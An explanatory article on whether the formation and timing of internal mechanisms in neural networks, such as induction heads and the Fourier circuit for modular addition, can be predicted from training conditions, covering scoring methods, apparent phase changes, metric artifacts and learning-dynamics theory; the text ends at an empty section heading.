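# Predicting Which Internal Mechanisms Form in Neural Networks, and When

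## What a mechanism is and what predicting one would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers choose the form of the function and the procedure that adjusts the values, but not how the finished network will do its task. Researchers who take trained networks apart often find organised pieces of computation that nobody designed, such as one that continues repeated text or one that adds numbers using trigonometry. A growing body of research is about whether anyone could have predicted these pieces from the conditions of training, or whether researchers can only describe them once they exist.

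### How training works

The adjustable values are the network's weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps:

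$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Weight decay adds a steady pull towards zero. With decay strength $\lambda$ the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

so each weight loses a fixed fraction of its size at every step unless the gradient keeps restoring it. Large weights therefore cost something to maintain.

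A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can look for when a mechanism appeared. A seed is the random number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different weights, so a single run cannot show whether a mechanism formed because of the training conditions or by chance.

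Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to that point. Where a key matches the query well, the head gives that position a large weight (it "attends" to the position) and copies information from it. After the last layer the model computes one number for every possible next token. This number is the token's logit, $z_i$, and the probabilities follow from

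$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Raising one token's logit by 3 while the others stay put multiplies its odds by about 20.

### An induction head, token by token

In the sequence A B C D A, each letter can stand for any token. B followed the first A, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers that produces this guess.

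At the start, each position holds only its own token and its place in the sequence. In the first attention layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final A matches any position whose preceding token was A.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied in by the first layer | Match for "preceded by A" |
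|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | D | C | no |
| 5 | A | D | no |

Only position 2 fits. The induction head attends there and copies the identity of the token it finds, which raises the logit of B. This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues define the induction head by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the attended token's logit.

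Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the mechanism needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at first, which leaves a single round of attention with nothing to match. They trained a small two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and read the algorithm off its weights. The first layer attends mostly to the previous position, the second layer matches on the token that the first has fetched, and the output layer returns what the second retrieves.

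Strictly speaking, the requirement concerns information, not the number of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning (using earlier text to improve prediction) that they otherwise never develop.

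The two heads together make up a mechanism, an identifiable part of a trained network's computation that causes a particular behaviour. A circuit is a mechanism described as a set of connected components. Here the components are the two heads, and they are connected because the induction head uses the information about preceding tokens that the previous-token head writes.

There is less agreement about how much of the computation one has to describe before it counts as a mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that some researchers demand a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard an induction head is only part of a mechanism, since one would still have to explain how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting it. Large models also have more than one way of copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025),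 in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or concepts alongside those that copy single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Anyone predicting that induction heads will form therefore has to specify whether they mean heads that copy tokens or heads that copy words and concepts.

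### What it computes, and why training produced it

The account above explains what an induction head computes, but not why gradient descent produced that algorithm. A model trained on text in which A always precedes B could do equally well with a stored table of pairs, and the two solutions would make different predictions only on pairs that were absent from the training text.

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied how a model works rather than why it works that way, a distinction drawn by Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Her example is image classifiers, which often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When experimenters prevented these neurons from developing during training, performance improved. Saphra suggests that such neurons may be vestigial, a product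 of early training that the finished model does not need. This would have been hard to discover from the final weights alone, because switching off a neuron after training can hurt performance for many reasons.

To ask why a mechanism formed is to ask about training pressures. A training pressure is any feature of the objective, data, architecture or optimiser that favours some mechanisms over others. Researchers have proposed six main kinds:

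- Parameter cost. Weight decay puts a price on parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), so it favours a mechanism that gets the same output from smaller weights.
- Complexity, meaning how much it takes to specify a solution. There are several measures and they need not agree.
- Learning speed. Gradient descent may reach one solution early even though another would give a lower loss in the end.
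- Explicit costs that a designer adds to the objective, for example a charge on active units or on long connections.
- Data statistics, such as how often sequences repeat.
- Architectural constraints, of which the two-layer requirement is a clear case.

These pressures overlap. Weight decay may favour a solution that is also simpler by some measure, so an experiment that varies only the decay cannot show whether the solution's small weights or its simplicity mattered.

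### Whether, which and when

"Predicting a mechanism" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One may predict whether a mechanism forms at all. This requires stating in advance which conditions will produce the mechanism and which will not, then training networks under both. The argument about shared information rules out induction heads in ordinary one-layer attention-only models, and Olsson and colleagues found them in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones. However, the argument shows only that two layers make induction heads possible, not that they will form. They would not help a two-layer model trained on text without repetition. Expecting a mechanism in the next model only because it appeared in every previous one would be extrapolation without an account of what the mechanism depends on.

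Predicting which mechanism forms means choosing between alternatives, such as the stored table and the induction head or, more generally, memorising the training examples and learning a rule that covers new ones. In a good prediction, the researcher says before training which one will form and what change in pressure would make the other form instead. The researcher then has to check inside the network, since the alternatives may behave identically on the training data. Almost any mechanism looks "simplest" under some measure of simplicity, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the result has not made a prediction, though it is easy to do this unintentionally.

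The third prediction is when a mechanism will form. In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training set. A theory could correctly predict that the general rule will displace memorisation and still be wrong about the delay by a factor of a hundred. For induction heads, Barez and colleagues cite a measured window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues examined. Muşat and colleagues come closer to a prediction. They derive from the training equations that formation time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple the formation time, at least for long contexts. Their derivation applies to a simplified transformer that starts from zero weights and has only three learnable parameters, and it would take separate evidence to show that anything similar holds for a language model.

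A fitted curve can be accurate without meeting this standard. Researchers routinely forecast the total loss of a large model by extending a trend from smaller ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI must study training as well as finished models, and they observe that one can fit past runs without understanding what drives the result. This matters when conditions change. For example, a curve fitted to runs at one context length gives no guidance at another, whereas a derived law predicts how the result should change with context length, and an experimenter can test that prediction.

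A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while a mechanism is forming, before behaviour visibly changes. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers usually construct such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to checkpoints saved earlier in training. Nearly all the evidence that progress measures give early warning is retrospective in this way.

A prediction also should not claim too much detail. Attention heads in the same layer are interchangeable when training begins, so we can reasonably predict that some head will do the copying, but not which one. Barez and colleagues report that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially, which suggests that a forecast of timing should give a range and be tested on several runs.

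### Three research programmes

Mechanistic interpretability usually studies finished models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the name to Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 for work that recovers algorithms from a network's weights. This work describes the mechanisms to be predicted. Without a tested description of the induction head, for example, nobody could tell whether a training run had produced one. Studying training could give interpretability researchers evidence they cannot get otherwise. Disabling a head in the final model shows that the model now depends on it for some ability. Barez and colleagues argue that this does not show the ability arose because the head formed, and that establishing this requires intervening on the head's formation.

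Developmental interpretability mainly studies how mechanisms form. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, presents it as an alignment research agenda based on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the geometry of the loss affects learning. Its tools are meant to detect the sudden arrival of dangerous capabilities and help prevent it. The agenda draws on the study of finished models, and its founding outline, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), uses the work on induction heads as one of its two motivating examples. Timaeus, a research organisation that pursues the agenda, now describes the aim more broadly as understanding how training data produces behaviour through the loss landscape. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applies the name to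 almost any study of how circuits emerge and change across checkpoints, including studies that don't use singular learning theory.

The third programme comes from *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), in which Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is already emerging. It will be a "learning mechanics", they argue, describing how gradients move a model through the space of possible weights, much as forces move a body. They are optimistic because the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit and every weight can be measured, so they see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information. They point to five lines of progress: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics tractable, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and regularities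 that recur across architectures and tasks. They also set seven requirements for the theory, which should be fundamental (starting from the training rule itself), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful, and humble about where it stops applying.

One of their examples concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its steepest curvature around the current weights. During gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the sharpness tends to climb to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there. Part of the reason is that on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $s$, one step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta s$. Once $s$ passes $2/\eta$, that factor drops below $-1$, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no quantitative explanation for why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks. The law is precise and easy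 to test, but it describes a coarse property of the whole network rather than any particular circuit.

Simon and colleagues accept that division of labour. They liken learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect their own theory to be too low-level to settle what a component means. They offer to help interpretability researchers with assumptions that often go unstated, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's activations or that circuits sit in particular components. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold, and it might also explain how mechanisms form. In return, they hope interpretability researchers will give them well-described phenomena to explain, especially induction heads. They regard developmental interpretability as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

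The requirement of humility is in some tension with predicting individual mechanisms. Simon and colleagues expect a mechanics suited to realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted settings, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. The quadratic law of Muşat and colleagues comes from such a setting. Exact theories of particular circuits and broad theories of large networks may eventually connect, but neither programme guarantees it.

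## Finding when a mechanism appeared and whether it appeared suddenly

To find when a mechanism appeared, researchers score each checkpoint for signs of it and then pick a point on the resulting curve. Their choices in both steps can change the estimated date, and some can make a gradual change look sudden. Induction heads are the best-studied case because researchers can test for them with random tokens alone.

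### Scoring an induction head

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models from scratch and compared several ways of scoring them. Each test uses a sequence of $n$ random tokens, normally 50, followed by a copy of the same sequence.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends:

$$\text{PS}^{(h,l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\, x_{i-(n-1)}\right)$$

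Here $\alpha^{(h,l)}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives, from position $i$, to the position $n-1$ places earlier, which holds the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. With $n = 50$, the head at position 51 should attend to position 2. A score of 1 would mean that all of the head's attention went to the correct position.

A head can score well on prefix matching without copying the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the attended token. The prefix-matching score is also misleading when the context (the text the model processes at once) is very short, because there are few positions to attend to. With four tokens, random attention gives each position at least 0.25 on average. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and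 concluded that a head would need to score 0.72 to beat chance at the 1% level with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. They decided that induction heads had not formed in any of their models with contexts that short.

Logit attribution measures what a head writes. The head's output $x^{(h,l)}$ passes through a matrix $W_O$ into the model's running vector, and a final matrix $U$ turns that vector into logits, so the head's direct contribution to every logit is

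$$C^{(h,l)} = \left(x^{(h,l)} W_O\right) U$$

The score compares how much the head boosts the correct token with how much it boosts the other tokens in the sequence. It leaves out the head's effects through later layers, which may matter in large models. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model that helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on a similar measure of direct copying. They guess that later layers process its output further.

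Associative recall tests the whole model. It has two versions, accuracy and mean rank:

$$\text{AR}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_{<i}) = x_i\}, \qquad \text{AR}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \text{rank}\left(x_i;\, f(x_{<i})\right)$$

Accuracy is the fraction of tokens for which the model's top prediction, given everything before, is correct. Mean rank is the average position of the correct token in the model's ranking of its vocabulary. Neither measure can identify the heads responsible. Accuracy also counts only top predictions, so in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens the correct token could rise from last to second without changing the score. In Aoyama and colleagues' plots for one 125-million-parameter model, all the measures changed at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others.

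### From a curve to a date

Aoyama and colleagues took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. The lines stand for an initial flat stretch, a rise and a plateau:

$$\hat{s}(t) = c + m_1 t + (m_2 - m_1)\max(0,\, t-\kappa_1) + (m_3 - m_2)\max(0,\, t-\kappa_2)$$

The slopes are $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, and the lines meet at two knots, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. The first knot is the emergence point. Earlier studies instead used the steepest part of the curve or the first checkpoint where the score passed a threshold.

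These rules pick out different points in the rise. Suppose a score stays at 0.05 for the first 100 million tokens, climbs in a straight line to 0.85 at 300 million, and then levels off. The first knot is at 100 million tokens, when the rise begins. The score crosses a threshold of 0.5 at about 213 million. If the rise were S-shaped instead, its steepest point would be near 200 million.

The choice of rule for dating a mechanism can change the conclusion as well as the estimated date. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the proportion of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the rise became steeper but its starting point did not move detectably. A steeper line reaches any given threshold sooner, so a researcher using a threshold rule could have concluded from the same data that the mechanism formed earlier.

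Judging how sudden the change was requires comparing the distance between the two knots with the length of training before the first. The knots alone aren't evidence of suddenness, because a three-line fit has two knots even when the curve bends gently.

### The induction-head phase change

The claim that induction heads form suddenly goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training, one run each. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which shows how much the text in between improves the model's predictions. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training. It then rose within a narrow window to about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the later token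 about one and a half times the probability of the earlier one.

Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The training loss also had its only bump there, a stretch where it fell faster than just before or after. The gain from context stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gets almost all of its advantage from the first few tokens of a passage.

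Predictions of individual tokens changed as one would expect if the models had begun to copy. Olsson and colleagues ran models from before and after the window on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The later models were better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

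The evidence that these changes happened abruptly is better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots for the small models, about one every 50 million tokens. For the large ones they had only 14 or 15, each at twice the step number of the last. In most of the large models, one snapshot comes at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so a change between them that took 50 million tokens would look the same as one that took a billion. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that two curves changing at the same time is weaker evidence when each has only 15 points.

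They also considered whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have caused the transition, and thought not. In the small models, however, the learning rate was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the transition at roughly 1 to 3 billion. They also suggest that the models may have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that appeared together, and would not be solely responsible for the rise in in-context learning.

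### Jumps that come from the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger because of how researchers score performance. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints from a single training run.

If a task's answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

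| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

If per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.95, exact-match accuracy rises from about 0.001 to about 0.60. It has reached only 0.04 at the halfway point, so nearly all of its improvement comes in the second half. Someone who saw only exact-match accuracy would think the ability had appeared late and suddenly.

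Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The GPT-3 family appeared to acquire multi-digit arithmetic abruptly under exact-match scoring, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

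This shows that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump inside the network. The jump in the score can still matter, since for some purposes, such as running a program, an answer with one wrong token is as useless as one with five. Some changes inside the network may still be sudden. The induction-head transition appears in measures that have no all-or-nothing step, including the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

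Some of the abruptness in prefix matching could come from the formula for attention weights. It is the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities, so attention weights respond unevenly to steady change. Suppose a head is choosing among 50 positions, and its match with the correct one exceeds its match with each of the others by $g$. The correct position then receives a share $e^g/(e^g + 49)$ of the attention, which is 0.13 when $g$ is 2, 0.53 when it is 4 and 0.89 when it is 6. Researchers can check this by measuring the matching directly in the model's weights, as Olsson and colleagues also did. In their small models, the weight-based measure correlated well with the prefix-matching score.

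### Progress that behaviour does not show

Even when a network's behaviour changes abruptly, the mechanism behind it may have been forming for a long time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed this for a simple problem called sparse parity. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network must learn which $k$ matter. Knowing only some of them doesn't help, because if the answer is $x_1 x_2 x_3$, someone who knows $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_3$ still has to guess.

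Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient slightly favours the relevant inputs from the start and that the network steadily amplifies this small difference, rather than trying combinations at random until it hits the right one, as the accuracy curve might suggest. They could see this progress during the flat stretch by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, even though the loss barely changed.

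Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to grokking, or delayed generalisation, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs to add two numbers modulo 113 (to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They first worked out what computation the finished network performed, then looked for it at earlier checkpoints.

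The network adds numbers by treating them as angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. The middle of the network combines them using the trigonometric identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

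and the matching identity for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit that contains a sum of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, one for each frequency in use. Each term is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A single frequency makes the right answer hard to distinguish, because at any frequency some wrong answer has a cosine of about 0.998, while the right answer has a cosine of 1. These close wrong answers are different for each frequency, so when the network adds the terms for several frequencies, only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. Researchers call the method a Fourier circuit because it relies on these waves.

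Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to separate this circuit from the rest of the network's computation. Restricted loss is the network's loss when everything except those frequencies is removed from its output. If it falls, the Fourier circuit is getting better at solving the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. If it rises, the network is relying less on memory, even for examples it has memorised.

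The two measures divided training into three phases. For about the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the data. The circuit formed between then and about epoch 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall during this phase, but ordinary training loss stayed low and ordinary test loss stayed high, so the network's behaviour showed no sign of the circuit. Test loss dropped sharply only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when the network discarded the memorised solution that had been interfering with the circuit's answers. Using test accuracy to date the circuit would therefore place the start of its formation thousands of epochs too late.

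Restricted loss is one of the retrospective measures Barez and colleagues warn about, because its five frequencies come from the finished network, and networks trained with different seeds learn different frequencies. Measuring how the weights move in the parity task doesn't require information from the finished network, but it reveals much less about what mechanism is forming.

### Sudden changes in a smooth average

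Averaging can hide sudden changes. If a model learns a thousand small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, and each skill accounts for a thousandth of the total improvement in loss, the total loss will fall smoothly.

Neel Nanda has conjectured that most circuits in real language models form in sudden transitions, and that the loss curve looks smooth because each circuit contributes so little to it. On this view, induction heads are unusual only in being useful enough for their formation to be visible in the loss curve. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar model, in which any ability that seems to develop gradually is a sum of discrete abilities that arrive at different times.

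Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such transitions in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split the change in each example's loss into parts that correspond to different directions in weight space, then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. On an arithmetic task and on natural language, they found groups with sharp improvements that the total loss did not show. The groups often corresponded to recognisable skills, which the method doesn't guarantee because it groups examples only by how their losses change. This supports the first half of Nanda's conjecture, that hidden jumps are common, but a jump in the loss on some examples doesn't show that a circuit formed.

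Quirke, Heindrich, Nanda and colleagues (2023) followed an actual circuit in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* and got a different answer. They studied a 70-million-parameter model from the Pythia series, whose developers released many training checkpoints. One of its neurons responds to German text. In the finished model, neurons in later layers complete common German three-token sequences only when the German neuron is active.

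The parts of this circuit appeared early and quickly. The model learned most of the German sequences around checkpoint 10, and the German neuron formed at about the same time. By checkpoint 13, the neuron's activity distinguished German from English with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.9. The connection between the parts took far longer to form. To measure it, Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average value on English text and measured how much worse the model predicted German. Fixing the neuron raised the loss by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 but by more than 10% at checkpoint 100.

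Whether this mechanism formed suddenly depends on how one defines it, because its components appeared in something like a jump but the circuit that joins them did not. Even the jump is open to doubt, because the model learned many other things around the same checkpoint. Quirke and colleagues suspect this happened partly because the learning rate was ramping up. They also chose sequences where the German neuron matters a lot, so the result may not hold for other sequences.

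A defender of the conjecture could argue, along the lines of Michaud and colleagues, that the gradual curve is an average over 189 sequences, each of which may have become attached to the neuron abruptly. Tracking when each sequence became attached could test this. But if those individual curves were also gradual, defenders could make the same argument about even smaller components. The conjecture is only testable if its supporters say in advance how small a circuit can be. Sudden formation is well documented for induction heads in small models, but there is at least one good counterexample, so the claim that "most circuits" form suddenly remains a guess.

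### Threshold, checkpoints and x-axis

A threshold used to date a mechanism has to be above the chance level, which varies with context length, and should ideally be chosen before looking at the curves. If raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the date a lot, the rise was too gradual for a single date to be as precise as it seems.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely any rule can date a mechanism's appearance. Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million and every 100 million up to a billion, with two more in the first million. This schedule is dense where they expected the change, but an emergence point at 250 million tokens would fall in a gap 100 million tokens wide. Public models often have fewer early checkpoints. The first available checkpoint for OLMo, an openly released family of models, comes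 after about 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public family with early enough checkpoints for their purpose.

Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much the emergence point varies by chance. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and context length, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the emergence point ranged from about 2% to 16%, so differences of a few per cent between single runs of these small models mean little.

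Measuring training in steps or in tokens can reverse the order in which models appear to acquire a mechanism. In Aoyama and colleagues' models with a context of 1,024 tokens, induction heads emerged after roughly 3,200 updates when the batch size was 16, and after roughly 810 when it was 512. The large-batch model needed about a quarter as many updates, but each update used 32 times as much text, so it needed about eight times as many tokens (about 430 million, compared with 53 million). Steps are the natural unit for studying how many times the weights must change, and tokens for studying how much data a mechanism requires.

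How sudden a change looks also depends on the length of the run plotted. On a linear axis, a change that lasts from 1 billion to 3 billion tokens takes up a fifth of the axis when the run is 10 billion tokens long. When the run is 300 billion tokens long, the same change takes up less than 1% of the axis and will look like a vertical line.

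## Learning speed and the origin of sudden change

Induction heads and the Fourier circuit both formed after a long period in which behaviour hardly changed. Ordinary gradient descent can produce this pattern without any change in the data or settings during training. If a mechanism has two parts and neither lowers the loss without the other, the gradient on each part depends on how much of the other already exists. Both parts start close to zero, so they grow very slowly at first, then faster as each increases the gradient on the other.

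### Two weights that multiply

The smallest example is a network with one input, one output and two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$. It multiplies its input by $u = ab$, and training should bring $u$ to a target $s$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$ and very small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

The rate for $a$ contains $b$, and the rate for $b$ contains $a$. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

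$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u\,(s - u).$$

While $u$ is tiny, it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, which at first amounts to almost nothing. The growth slows again as $u$ gets close to $s$. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. Setting $u = s/2$ gives the halfway time, $\ln(s/u_0 - 1)/(2s)$. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes $\ln(81)/(2s)$, or about $2.2/s$.

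| Case | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Rise, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $s = 1$, $u_0 = 0.001$ | 2.36 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.2 |
| Product, $s = 0.5$, $u_0 = 0.001$ | 4.02 | 6.21 | 8.41 | 4.4 |
| Product, $s = 1$, $u_0 = 0.000001$ | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.2 |
| Single weight, $s = 1$, $u_0 = 0.001$ | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.2 |

One unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the first halfway point comes after about 3,450 steps.

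The last row is for a network with only one weight, which follows $du/dt = s - u$. Its rise takes exactly as long as the product's. Multiplying weights adds a wait before the rise but doesn't make the rise faster, and the change looks sudden because the wait is long compared with the rise. Starting from a smaller product lengthens the wait without changing how long the rise takes. A weaker target lengthens both the wait and the rise.

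The wait also requires both weights to start small. If $b$ were already 1 and $a$ were 0, the gradient on $a$ would be at full strength from the first step. So if an experimenter supplies one part ready-made, the other should form without a plateau. Adding parts lengthens the wait. With two weights that each start at about 0.032, the halfway time is 3.45, as shown in the table, and a third weight of the same size raises it to about 31.

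### Deep linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that this equation describes whole deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no other operation in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the gradient on each of the network's matrices depends on the others, so training still has plateaus and jumps.

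Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and desired outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the initial weights line up with the patterns, each pattern independently follows $du/dt = 2u(s-u)$. Learning a pattern takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns stronger patterns first. Someone who knows the data and the size of the initial weights can therefore predict before training when each pattern will appear.

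They tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. It closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights, even though the patterns interfere with one another when training starts this way. It also matched a network with a tanh nonlinearity reasonably well, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

Simon and colleagues report that the tendency to learn one component at a time gets stronger with smaller initial weights, greater depth, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on weight size. In the opposite, "lazy" regime, a network's outputs are scaled so that tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and training behaves like a linear problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the theory to networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, by working out how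 the linear modules within these networks train. There are also solvable models of attention and of modular arithmetic, but Simon and colleagues find no unified framework for networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data. The product equation is therefore only an analogy for a transformer until someone shows which quantities multiply.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

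An induction circuit looks like a natural case, since the previous-token head and the induction head seem useless apart. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated it by clamping, which meant overwriting chosen activations (the intermediate values a network computes) at every training step while gradient descent kept adjusting the weights. Most earlier studies, including one by Gautam Reddy in 2023, had tracked quantities that change along with the circuit. Such measurements can show that several parts grew together, but not which one delayed the others.

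Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the two images, and the network had to give that image's label. They drew the labels at random for each sequence from a set of five, so memorising them did not help. The network soon reached 50% accuracy, because it had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99% just as induction heads formed.

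Singh and colleagues used clamping to separate three sub-circuits, each of which develops smoothly. They propose that the interaction between the sub-circuits causes the jump. One sub-circuit copies the label from the attended position to the output. Researchers had generally assumed this step was easy and had concentrated on how the circuit finds the right position. Properties of the data also changed when the jump happened, and examining how each sub-circuit responded to the data made this effect easier to understand. These results are good evidence that smoothly growing parts can produce a sudden change in a real transformer, but they don't establish that the parts combine according to the simple product equation.

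Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on. Every head could learn the task alone, but the jump came somewhat later than with all eight. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to become an induction head in the full network, and it ended up the strongest. They suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. But the second head to become an induction head in the full network was among the slowest alone, perhaps because the first head helped it in the full network. One could thus have predicted the first induction head, but not the second, from how fast each head learns in isolation.

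### A model with two growing quantities

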